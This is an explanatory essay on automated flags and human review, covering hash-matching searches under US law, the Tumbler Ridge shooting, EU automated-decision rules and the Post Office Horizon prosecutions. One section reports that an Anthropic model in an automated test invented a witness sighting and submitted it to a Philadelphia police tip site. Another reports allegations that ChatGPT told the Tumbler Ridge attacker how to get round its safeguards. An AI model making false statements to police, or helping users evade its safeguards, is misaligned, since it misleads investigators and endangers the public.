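According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Gasper* (full text on FindLaw), PhotoDNA matched a 16-second video from Gasper's account, and Snapchat reported it on 13 January 2023 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards such reports to the police. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched the video. NCMEC ran its own hash comparison, which matched the video with visually similar files that NCMEC had already viewed and categorised.

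An analyst at Wisconsin's Department of Justice was the first person to open the video, and did so without a warrant. The department then got Gasper's name and address from his internet provider. A detective in Waukesha County also watched the video without a warrant, then used the report and what he had seen to get a warrant to search Gasper's home and devices. Police found ten illegal files on Gasper's phone, and he admitted storing such material there.

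The trial judge excluded the evidence, partly because nobody at Snapchat had "eyeballed" the video. The judge also thought MD5 unreliable because two different files can, in theory, share a code, although the detective had testified that MD5 played no part in the match. An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that Gasper could not reasonably expect privacy because Snapchat bans such material and tells users that it scans for it. In January 2026 the state's highest court also ruled for the prosecution, but relied on the private search doctrine.

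The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a package that a forklift had damaged, found bags of white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. The employees repacked the box before agents arrived. The Supreme Court held that an agent could reopen it without a warrant because there was "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance.

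In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake. The boxes had explicit descriptions. One employee held a film up to the light but could not make out the pictures. The FBI then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Supreme Court threw out that evidence. According to the lead opinion, people could only infer what was on the films until the FBI watched them.

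A video that software has matched but nobody has watched partly resembles both the powder and the film. The software has examined the whole file, as the Federal Express employees examined the box, but people at the company can only infer from a label what the video shows.

### Whether a match is as good as a look

Courts have reached opposite conclusions about files like Gasper's.

| Decision | Court | Did police need a warrant? | Main reason |
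|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No | Software had already inspected the files, and opening them only confirmed the match |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No | The match made it virtually certain what the officer would see |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | The officer saw details that nobody at the company had seen |
| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes | As in *Wilson* |
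| *Gasper* (2026) | Wisconsin Supreme Court | No | As in *Miller* |

*Miller* contains the best argument for letting the police open flagged files without a warrant. Google's software had matched two files with images that Google employees had viewed before, so the detective who opened them was virtually certain to see the same pictures. The Sixth Circuit also compared the software with a human witness. The police may check an employee's report of a picture without a warrant, even though she may have only glanced at it and remembered it wrongly. The software's hash comparison is more accurate than her memory, so it would be strange to require a warrant to check its match.

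The majority in *Gasper* agreed, and added that watching one short video lets a detective find out whether a tip deserves further investigation before anyone searches a house. Someone the software had wrongly flagged would probably prefer that the detective check the video first.

*Wilson* and *Maher* depended on how much an officer learns by viewing a flagged file. From a match alone, he knows that the file resembles one on a list, but not what happens in it. Courthouse News reports that Justice Rebecca Dallet accepted this argument in a separate opinion in *Gasper*, although she agreed that the trial judge should not have excluded the evidence. The detective's conduct supports her view, because if watching the video had added nothing to the match, he could have described the match to a judge and left the video closed until he had a warrant.

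The majority replied that it makes no sense for Gasper to have no privacy interest in the video but keep one in its details. This reply assumes that the match had already ended his privacy interest in the video, which was the point in dispute.

*Miller* is most persuasive when the new file is an exact copy of one that a person has seen. The *Gasper* majority described PhotoDNA as a pixel-by-pixel analysis, but the detective had testified that the program compares the similarity of pieces. Comparing similarity lets the program catch altered copies, but it also means that a match does not guarantee an identical file. The same detective provided the evidence of reliability, saying that no PhotoDNA match he received had ever turned out to be wrong. That is encouraging, but a court that relies on near certainty should arguably also ask for the program's measured error rate.

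Gasper has asked the United States Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The Court's docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference of 28 September 2026. According to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026), the state replied that the case is a "poor vehicle" for settling the disagreement because the prosecution is unfinished and would go ahead even without the video. Gasper's lawyer has said that he will also challenge the search warrant in the trial court.

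A company can avoid most of this dispute by having an employee view flagged files before reporting them. A Google employee did so in *State v. Rauch Sharak*, which the same Wisconsin court decided in February 2026, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). The police then opened the same files without a warrant. The defendant argued that Google was working for the government when it scanned his account, but the court disagreed, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026). If Google had been working for the government, the private search doctrine would not have applied, because the police could otherwise get around the Fourth Amendment by asking companies to search for them.

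If employees check flagged files, someone has to look at pictures of child abuse all day, and a large service may produce more flags than its staff can view. But an employee's check would satisfy the objection in *Wilson* and *Maher* as long as the police opened only what the employee had seen.

### When the software is guessing

The reasoning in *Miller* does not extend easily to classifiers. A hash match links a new file to an old one that somebody has seen, so a person already knows roughly what an officer will find. When a classifier flags a new photograph, nobody has seen a copy. If only 8% of flags are correct, as in the invented example, an officer who opens the flagged files will mostly see innocent people's private pictures.

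Even a much better classifier would probably fail the test from *Jacobsen*. The test requires virtual certainty, which a federal appeals court quoted by the *Gasper* majority has explained as no more than a "remote or highly unlikely possibility" of finding something else significant. If 90% of a classifier's flags are right, an officer who opens 50 flagged pictures will see about five that were wrongly flagged and that the police should not have seen.

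The majority in *Gasper* did, however, write that even if PhotoDNA were unreliable, it was unclear how that would affect the analysis, because the doctrine concerns what the private party searched. A prosecutor could argue from this that the police may open whatever a classifier flags, because the classifier has also processed every pixel of the photograph. But under that argument the police could see more innocent pictures as the software got worse, which conflicts with the majority's own requirement of virtual certainty. The majority said it did not need to decide the point, and a later court would have good reason not to rely on the passage.

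Under *Wilson* and *Maher*, the police would clearly need a warrant to open a photograph that a classifier had flagged and no employee had seen. A warrant requires only probable cause, which is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. If the police can show that 60% of a classifier's flags are correct, a judge might well find a "fair probability" that the photograph is illegal and let them open it, though 60% would be far too low to justify opening it without a warrant.

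The warrant application would also show a judge the error rate before anyone lost their privacy. If the company could not supply the rate, or if it was as low as 8%, the judge could refuse, and an employee would have to look at the picture first. The delay could matter when the picture suggests that someone is abusing a child now, but American law already lets police act without a warrant in some emergencies.

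Text classifiers have a further problem because the same words can be a threat, a joke or part of a novel. An employee who reads the conversation can often tell which it is, but not always what the writer will do next.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. Van Rootselaar then committed suicide.

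OpenAI had known about one of Van Rootselaar's accounts for months. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some thought the posts signaled real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

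CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation for not reporting the account to the police. The company reported users only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that this user's activity did not. It said it tried not to report people too readily, because police arriving unannounced at someone's home can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns.

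The flag was correct in that the software found what OpenAI had built it to find, and people then reviewed it. They could verify what Van Rootselaar had written, but not what Van Rootselaar would do. Someone can check a hash match by opening the file, whereas a flag on a violent conversation leads reviewers to predict what a person will do, and they cannot confirm that prediction by rereading the conversation.

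The attack came seven or eight months after the posts, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. If so, the reviewers applied the threshold correctly and the threshold was the problem. Requiring imminent danger makes sense for deciding whether to send armed officers to a house at once, but it makes less sense for deciding whether to tell the police anything, because they can respond to a warning by checking their records or speaking to the family.

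In this case there were records to check. Police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Van Rootselaar had also used the online games platform Roblox to simulate a massacre in a shopping mall. OpenAI had the conversations, Roblox had the simulation and the police knew about the visits, but nobody could consider all three together. Investigators are supposed to put such fragments together before a decision is made, although doing so after an arrest can be unfair to a suspect, as the *Privette* court recognised.

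No one can know whether a warning in June would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the household, and they might have found no lawful reason to do more. Hindsight also makes it easy to see that one account mattered. Novelists describe shootings to chatbots, and so do people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts. Some of those frightened people may stop talking to anyone if they expect the police to hear about it.

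Suppose that one in 1,000 users whose posts are as worrying as Van Rootselaar's will attack someone, and that a warning gives the police a one in ten chance of preventing it. A company would then have to report 10,000 people to prevent one attack. If the police sent armed officers to the door after every report, some visits would end badly, perhaps with a death, and the policy might do more harm than good. If most reports led only to a search of police records and a conversation, many people would think them worthwhile to save eight lives.

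OpenAI's reviewers could have improved these odds. About a dozen employees debated this account, so it was probably much more alarming than most. If one in 100 users this alarming would attack, the company would have to report 1,000 people instead of 10,000. The real figures are unknown, so a company that sets a reporting threshold is guessing at them, even if it never writes the guess down.

Banning the account was meant to protect OpenAI's service from misuse, and it did little for anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* describes how the attacker also got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the attacker.

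In September 2026, a journalist who had obtained some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT reported that it had told the attacker how to get around its safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) gives the Canadian government's reaction. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation that the chatbot joined in graphic violent fantasies during the months before the attack. If these reports are right, some of the most worrying conversations happened after the ban, on a second account that OpenAI had not connected with the first.

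After the shooting, Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, with a list of changes. The company would get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous ones. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and strengthen its rules for contacting the police when conversations become "an imminent and credible risk".

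A direct contact should help, since an employee who is unsure whom to call may be less likely to call anyone. But the wording about risk is almost the same as what OpenAI had used to explain its silence, so the effect depends largely on whether its reviewers now read "imminent" less strictly. A clearer rule might set two thresholds. The company would call emergency services about an imminent attack, and send a written report about a credible but less urgent danger, attaching the conversations and stating plainly what it could not check.

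The public still knows little about what the reviewers saw in June, because most of the account comes from anonymous sources and OpenAI's own statements. More may come out in court. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over its role. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting.

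### A false tip about a murder

In the case of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people at a company had true information and did not pass it to the police. Five months after the shooting, software sent false information to the police in Philadelphia without anyone at its company knowing.

The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips about old cases. At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, it received a message from Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text of the message.

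Anthropic had been running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. So the model filled in the tip form as one of these tasks, although it had no information about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, according to which the web page contained no description of the killer that anyone could match.

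CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police unit that vets tips. The tip therefore did not mislead a detective. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, stopped the tests and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the message in the website's records only after Anthropic told them.

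The department said its safeguards had limited the harm. It said that people review every tip before anyone follows it up, that a tip is "a lead to assess" and not an established fact, and that investigators look for corroboration. This is the right policy, but the incident did not test it, because the spam filter stopped the message before any reviewer saw it. Officials have not said why. If the filter detected something technical about how the message arrived, it may work well against similar messages. If it reacted to the vague wording, it may also be discarding messages from real witnesses, who often remember little about a night years ago.

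A careful reviewer might have noticed that the sender referred to a description that wasn't on the page. But the police sometimes hold back descriptions, so a detective might instead have wondered whether the sender knew something the public didn't. If the detective already suspected a man who lived nearby, a sighting of someone "matching the description" on that street would have looked like independent support, although the model had only repeated the location from the police's own page.

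Interviewing the sender would have been the best check. No witness existed, so the detective would have found nobody to question, but that alone would not have exposed the tip as false, because real witnesses also give wrong telephone numbers or change their minds about talking.

One false tip wastes perhaps an hour, but a program can write thousands. If a tip line receives 1,000 messages a month and 50 are useful, one message in 20 is useful. If a program sends another 9,000 invented messages, that falls to one in 200. Reviewers who had read nothing useful all week could easily miss the message that would solve a case. Police could ask senders to prove that they are human, but some people will only share information about a murder anonymously.

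Pennsylvania makes it an offence to claim to give police information about a crime when you know you have none. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the law refers to "a person". A model is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so the offence seems to apply to neither the model nor anyone at Anthropic.

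Anthropic said that this and the other incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact". It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. The police, with good reason, called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the filter had let the message through, a detective could have worked from it for 81 days before anyone at Anthropic told him it was false.

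## European rules: credit scores, passenger screening and biometric matches

When police act on a flag, American courts usually ask whether the officers had enough evidence, whereas the question under European Union law is often whether a person really made the decision. An organisation can put an employee at the end of an automated process without giving her the time, information or freedom to disagree with it. The EU has tried to prevent this in credit scoring, airline passenger screening and biometric matching, which identifies people by physical features such as their faces.

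The most general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

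The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A lender could pay somebody to click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends it, then say that a person made the decision. A company that only supplies the recommendation could say even more simply that it never decides anything.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used that defence, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected it in December 2023. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to do something in future, such as repay a loan, by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did.

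The woman, whom the court calls OQ, asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU what Article 22 meant.

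Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. To settle the other two conditions, the CJEU looked at what lenders did with the scores. The Wiesbaden court had found that "in almost all cases" banks refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 therefore prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the borrower has not objected.

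The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave borrowers with nobody to ask for an explanation of their score. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

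Many suppliers could say, as SCHUFA did, that their systems only report. After this judgment, a supplier cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling its product advisory, because customers may still follow the product's output almost every time. A program that ranks job applicants could be making decisions about them if the employer never looks below the top twenty. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* predicts effects beyond banking. The ruling does not directly govern a detective's facial recognition search, because the EU has a separate directive on data protection in police work.

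It is unclear which exception a credit agency could use. The contract exception may not apply, because the borrower wants a contract with the bank, not with the agency. She could give explicit consent, but her consent is hardly free if she cannot get a loan without it. National law could authorise scoring, and Germany has a provision about it. But the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether this was enough, because the provision regulates how companies use a score and not how an agency produces one.

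### Answering for somebody else's choice

One objection to the judgment is that it makes the producer of a score responsible for how someone else uses it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency now has to comply with Article 22, where one might have expected only the lender to.

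If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60, the agency is probably making decisions about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, even though it calculates the scores in the same way for both. The agency may not know that the banks use its scores differently. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that a score is less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit is, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

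The objection is weak in SCHUFA's own case. A company that sells credit scores to banks must have a good idea of how banks use them. It can ask its customers how often they depart from a score and refuse to supply those who never do. The judgment also does not excuse a bank that refuses people automatically. The objection is stronger for a small supplier whose customer starts following its software blindly without telling anyone, because the supplier could then be breaking the law without knowing it.

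How often lenders follow a score is also an imperfect measure of whether their staff are making decisions. Loan officers might read every applicant's payslips and bank statements carefully and still refuse 97 of every 100 people with low scores, because the scores predict repayment well. Officers who never open the file could refuse just as many. The words "draws strongly" fit the second group much better than the first, but a count of refusals cannot distinguish them. A bank could find out by having its officers decide some applications before they see the score. If they refuse nearly the same people as they would with the score, the score is not determining their decisions.

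### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA judgment established that an agency may owe people an explanation but, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes, it did not settle how much the agency must tell them. The CJEU took up that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was nonetheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

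The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" well enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used. If the company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to tell an authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. So an agency can no longer settle the matter by answering, as SCHUFA answered OQ, that the factors and weights are secret.

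CK's case shows why a score alone is not enough to challenge a decision. Her good score seemed inconsistent with her failed credit check. Dun & Bradstreet might have confused her with another customer or used a different assessment from the one she saw, or the operator might have set an unusually strict cut-off. She would need different evidence to challenge each of these, and until she knew which had happened, she could only insist that she paid her bills.

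An explanation also helps the employee who is supposed to make the decision. If the agency tells the operator only that CK failed, even a conscientious employee has nothing to check. If it reports that CK failed because of an unpaid bill at an address in Graz, the employee can ask CK whether she has ever lived there.

### Passengers whom the software flags

A reviewer who knows the reasons for a flag must also be willing to reject it. The people who review matches in the EU's airline passenger screening are clearly willing to do so, because they reject most matches.

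EU law requires airlines to send the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the Union to a national office called a passenger information unit. The details arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's review of the scheme (2020). The unit's software compares them with lists of wanted people and looks for patterns that suggest crime, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. The unit's staff then review each match and decide whether to pass it to the police or another authority, which decides what to do about the passenger.

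The human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged this scheme. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld it, but only by reading strict conditions into it. The court was concerned about the number of errors, noting that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had shown that the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it identified.

The court relied on the European Commission's percentages, which differ slightly from this. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers. Staff passed on 0.11% of passengers, so they dropped about 81% of the people flagged, slightly less than five in six. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so staff dropped about 84%.

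The German police confirmed a much smaller share of matches. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), their system produced 111,588 technical matches in 2019, and staff confirmed only 1,960, or less than 2%. Some matches were duplicates, so this figure is not directly comparable with the Commission's percentages, which count passengers. Many others arose because two people had similar names and the airline had not supplied a date of birth. Much of the reviewers' work must therefore be checking whether a passenger with a common name is the wanted person. Humans can do this well because they can look up facts that the software did not have.

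The CJEU held that the whole scheme essentially depends on this review working properly, and it set out what the review requires:

- A person must review every match individually.
- The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for judging whether someone may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the match is discriminatory.
- The unit must not pass a match on unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion.
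- The unit must keep records of the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The police may not take a decision that seriously affects a passenger only because of the software's result. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

The last condition goes further than anything in the SCHUFA judgment because it both requires a human opinion and settles whether that opinion or the software's prevails. Such a rule would have helped the staff who cancelled the alert at Kenwood High School, provided the officers on their way to the school had known that a review had taken place.

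The court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give each one, without human involvement, because EU law requires the units to set the criteria in advance. The court added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had flagged a passenger, which could make the review redundant and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result in court.

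The wording of the ban may not cover a program that learns its criteria from past cases and then keeps them fixed while in use, since a human could approve those criteria beforehand. But the court's concern about opacity applies just as much to such a program. A reviewer has little way to check a score of 0.8 from a program that nobody can explain, whereas she can check a similar name against a date of birth.

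### How many wrong matches are too many

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, disagrees with the court's conclusion. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that the error rate of five in six in the court's own figures should be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. Another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticises the court for never saying how many false positives would make a system disproportionate.

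The court replied to the argument about suitability that false positives limit the scheme's usefulness but do not destroy it, because the software has already helped to identify dangerous passengers. The Commission gives the example of a previously unknown passenger whom police arrested with 4 kg of heroin after software flagged the booking. The software used criteria that officials had drawn up after catching other smugglers.

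Whether five wrong matches in six are too many depends mostly on what happens to the five people wrongly matched. If a reviewer rejects a match before the plane lands, the passenger has suffered a real loss of privacy because a stranger has looked at her travel plans, but nobody has stopped or searched her. The Commission regards false positives as a greater intrusion than storing the data, because they bring a passenger's details to the attention of staff.

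The percentages show how many people staff passed on, but not how many of those people had done anything wrong, so they cannot be used to work out how often the reviewers were right. If one in ten had done something wrong, about 990 innocent passengers in every million would still have come to the attention of the police after human review. Judging the scheme would require knowing what the police found and how many criminals the software or the reviewers missed.

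### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many more systems. Under Article 14, suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must provide them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match, though the rule has exceptions. Article 26(10) restricts decisions based solely on such a match.

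None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new date depends on whether a high-risk system stands alone or forms part of a product that already has to meet EU safety rules.

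| Duty | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Already |
| Individual review of passenger matches | Airline booking data | Already |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, biometrics and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
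| AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 26(10) | Remote biometric matches | 2 December 2027 |

Some systems may remain exempt from the duties for longer, because the Act also has a grace period, whose scope the amendments clarify. The delay does not release lenders that use credit scores from human review, because Article 22 already applies to them. Since the SCHUFA judgment, it also applies to many of the companies that supply the scores.

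### Two people and one ranked list

The value of the two-person rule depends on what "separately" means. Suppose a program ranks ten faces by similarity and gives the first a score of 94%. One officer confirms the first face. A colleague then opens the same screen, sees the same ranking and score, and perhaps the first officer's tick, and confirms it too. Although two people have approved the match, the second saw strong cues to agree.

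Even if the second officer works separately from the first, the two may make the same mistake. Suppose a program produces 1,000 false matches, and each officer would wrongly confirm 100 of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would both confirm only about 10 of the same matches. But suppose 80 of the 100 are such close lookalikes that anybody would confirm them, and each officer confirms the other 20 through carelessness. Then they will both confirm about 80, because they will seldom both be careless on the same match. If the second officer copies the first, they will both confirm all 100.

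A second reviewer is more useful when carelessness is the main problem. If only 20 of the 100 were close lookalikes and carelessness accounted for the other 80, two separate reviewers would both confirm about 27, so the second would prevent nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. A police force therefore needs to know why its reviewers make mistakes to judge how many a second reviewer would prevent.

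A force could make the second review more independent by giving the reviewer the ten faces in random order, without the scores or her colleague's answer, and asking her which of them, if any, shows the person on camera. If she picked the same face as her colleague, the ranking could not have influenced her choice. But both reviewers would still be choosing from faces that the software had selected for their resemblance to that person, a weakness that also undermines a line-up after a facial recognition search.

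To overcome that weakness, one of the two could work from different evidence. She might compare the candidate with a side view from another camera, or find out whether he was in the country that day. The second check is corroboration, but a rule that two people must confirm a match seems to require only verification, so a force could probably comply without looking for other evidence.

Article 26(10) may help here. The better reading is that it requires a police force to have some evidence besides the resemblance, such as a bank record or a witness who knows the man. A decision based only on a match arguably still rests solely on that match, even after two people have confirmed it. The force might reply that the decision also rests on the judgement of two trained officers, but if courts accepted this, the restriction would add very little wherever two people had already confirmed a match.

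The conditions in the passenger case suggest how to make the confirmation more than a formality. Each reviewer could apply written criteria for comparing features such as the ears, the hairline and any scars, and record her reasons before seeing her colleague's. A supervisor or regulator could then look for pairs who always agree and give their reasons in the same words.

Reviewers, like loan officers, might always agree with the program because it is rarely wrong, rather than because they are careless. The force could test this by occasionally adding a false match of its own, with a high score and a prominent place on the list. If both reviewers confirmed most of these false matches, each was probably relying on the software, even if they worked separately.

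## Prosecutions based on Post Office accounting records

A reviewer can reject a wrong flag only if she can find out that it is wrong. When accounting software reported that money was missing from their branches, hundreds of people who ran local post offices in Britain had no way to find out whether the figures were wrong. The Post Office treated the figures as correct, and courts relied on them to convict people of theft and false accounting.

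The state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon kept each branch's accounts and showed when they did not balance. It was not artificial intelligence and had no authority to decide what happened next. Post Office staff decided what to do about the subpostmaster, the self-employed manager who ran the branch. They dismissed some subpostmasters, sued some and prosecuted others. The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided whether to take someone to court.

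### How money could seem to go missing

Horizon recorded what a branch sold, took in and paid out, and used this to work out how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall. This could happen because the subpostmaster or an assistant had stolen money, someone had given a customer too much change, or Horizon's figure was wrong.

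Suppose a customer deposits £500 in cash and a fault makes the software record the deposit twice. The branch has received £500 but its accounts show £1,000, so it appears to be £500 short. The subpostmaster cannot find the mistake by recounting the cash, because the mistake is in the accounts.

People outside the branch could also change its accounts. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for over 15 years, told the House of Lords that a Fujitsu office had altered subpostmasters' balances (Hansard, *Committee (2nd Day)*, 2026). If somebody in that office made a wrong entry, it could create a shortfall that nothing at the counter had caused.

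To show that a shortfall was false, a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records of faults and of changes to her accounts. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports evidence that the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs a subpostmaster would not notice, and that it did not tell the people it prosecuted about them. A subpostmaster could tell the court that she had not taken the money and did not know where it had gone, but this was weak evidence of her innocence because a thief would also say it.

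The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust". Even if Horizon was right about nearly every branch, most of the shortfalls it reported could have been false. Suppose that in one month, among 10,000 branches, subpostmasters steal money at five branches and software errors create false shortfalls at 20 others. Horizon is right about 99.8% of the branches, but only five of the 25 shortfalls, or 20%, come from theft. Ordinary miscounting, which these invented figures leave out, would lower that share further.

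Investigators could have looked for corroboration, such as unexplained deposits in the subpostmaster's bank account. Finding no trace of the money would have given them more reason to ask whether it had ever existed. It would not have cleared the subpostmaster, because someone who steals £50,000 may hide it well.

### The presumption that the computer was working

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common law presumption, one that comes from judges' decisions, not an Act of Parliament.

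Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party who wanted to use a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the records. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the records inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule. The Post Office supported the change, which would make its prosecutions easier. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

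Paul Marshall, a legal writer cited in Solicitors Journal, calls the Law Commission's advice a "colossal" error. He argues that it wrongly assumed that an operator can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what the operator typed. The duplicated deposit would contradict both assumptions, since the subpostmaster entered it correctly and the software showed her no sign of the error.

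After the repeal, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it no longer had to begin by showing that the computer worked. An accused person who blamed the computer therefore had to find evidence of a fault. This moved the burden of checking the records from the Post Office, which could ask Fujitsu about faults, to subpostmasters, who usually didn't know what to ask for.

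It is hard to say how many convictions depended on the presumption. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that lawyers apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases, but that it influenced those cases anyway. Solicitors Journal says that the Post Office used it successfully to convict people. Some judges may have trusted computers even without a legal rule. The Labour peer Lord Beamish described the case of June Tooby, a postmistress who used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. She told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but Beamish said the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

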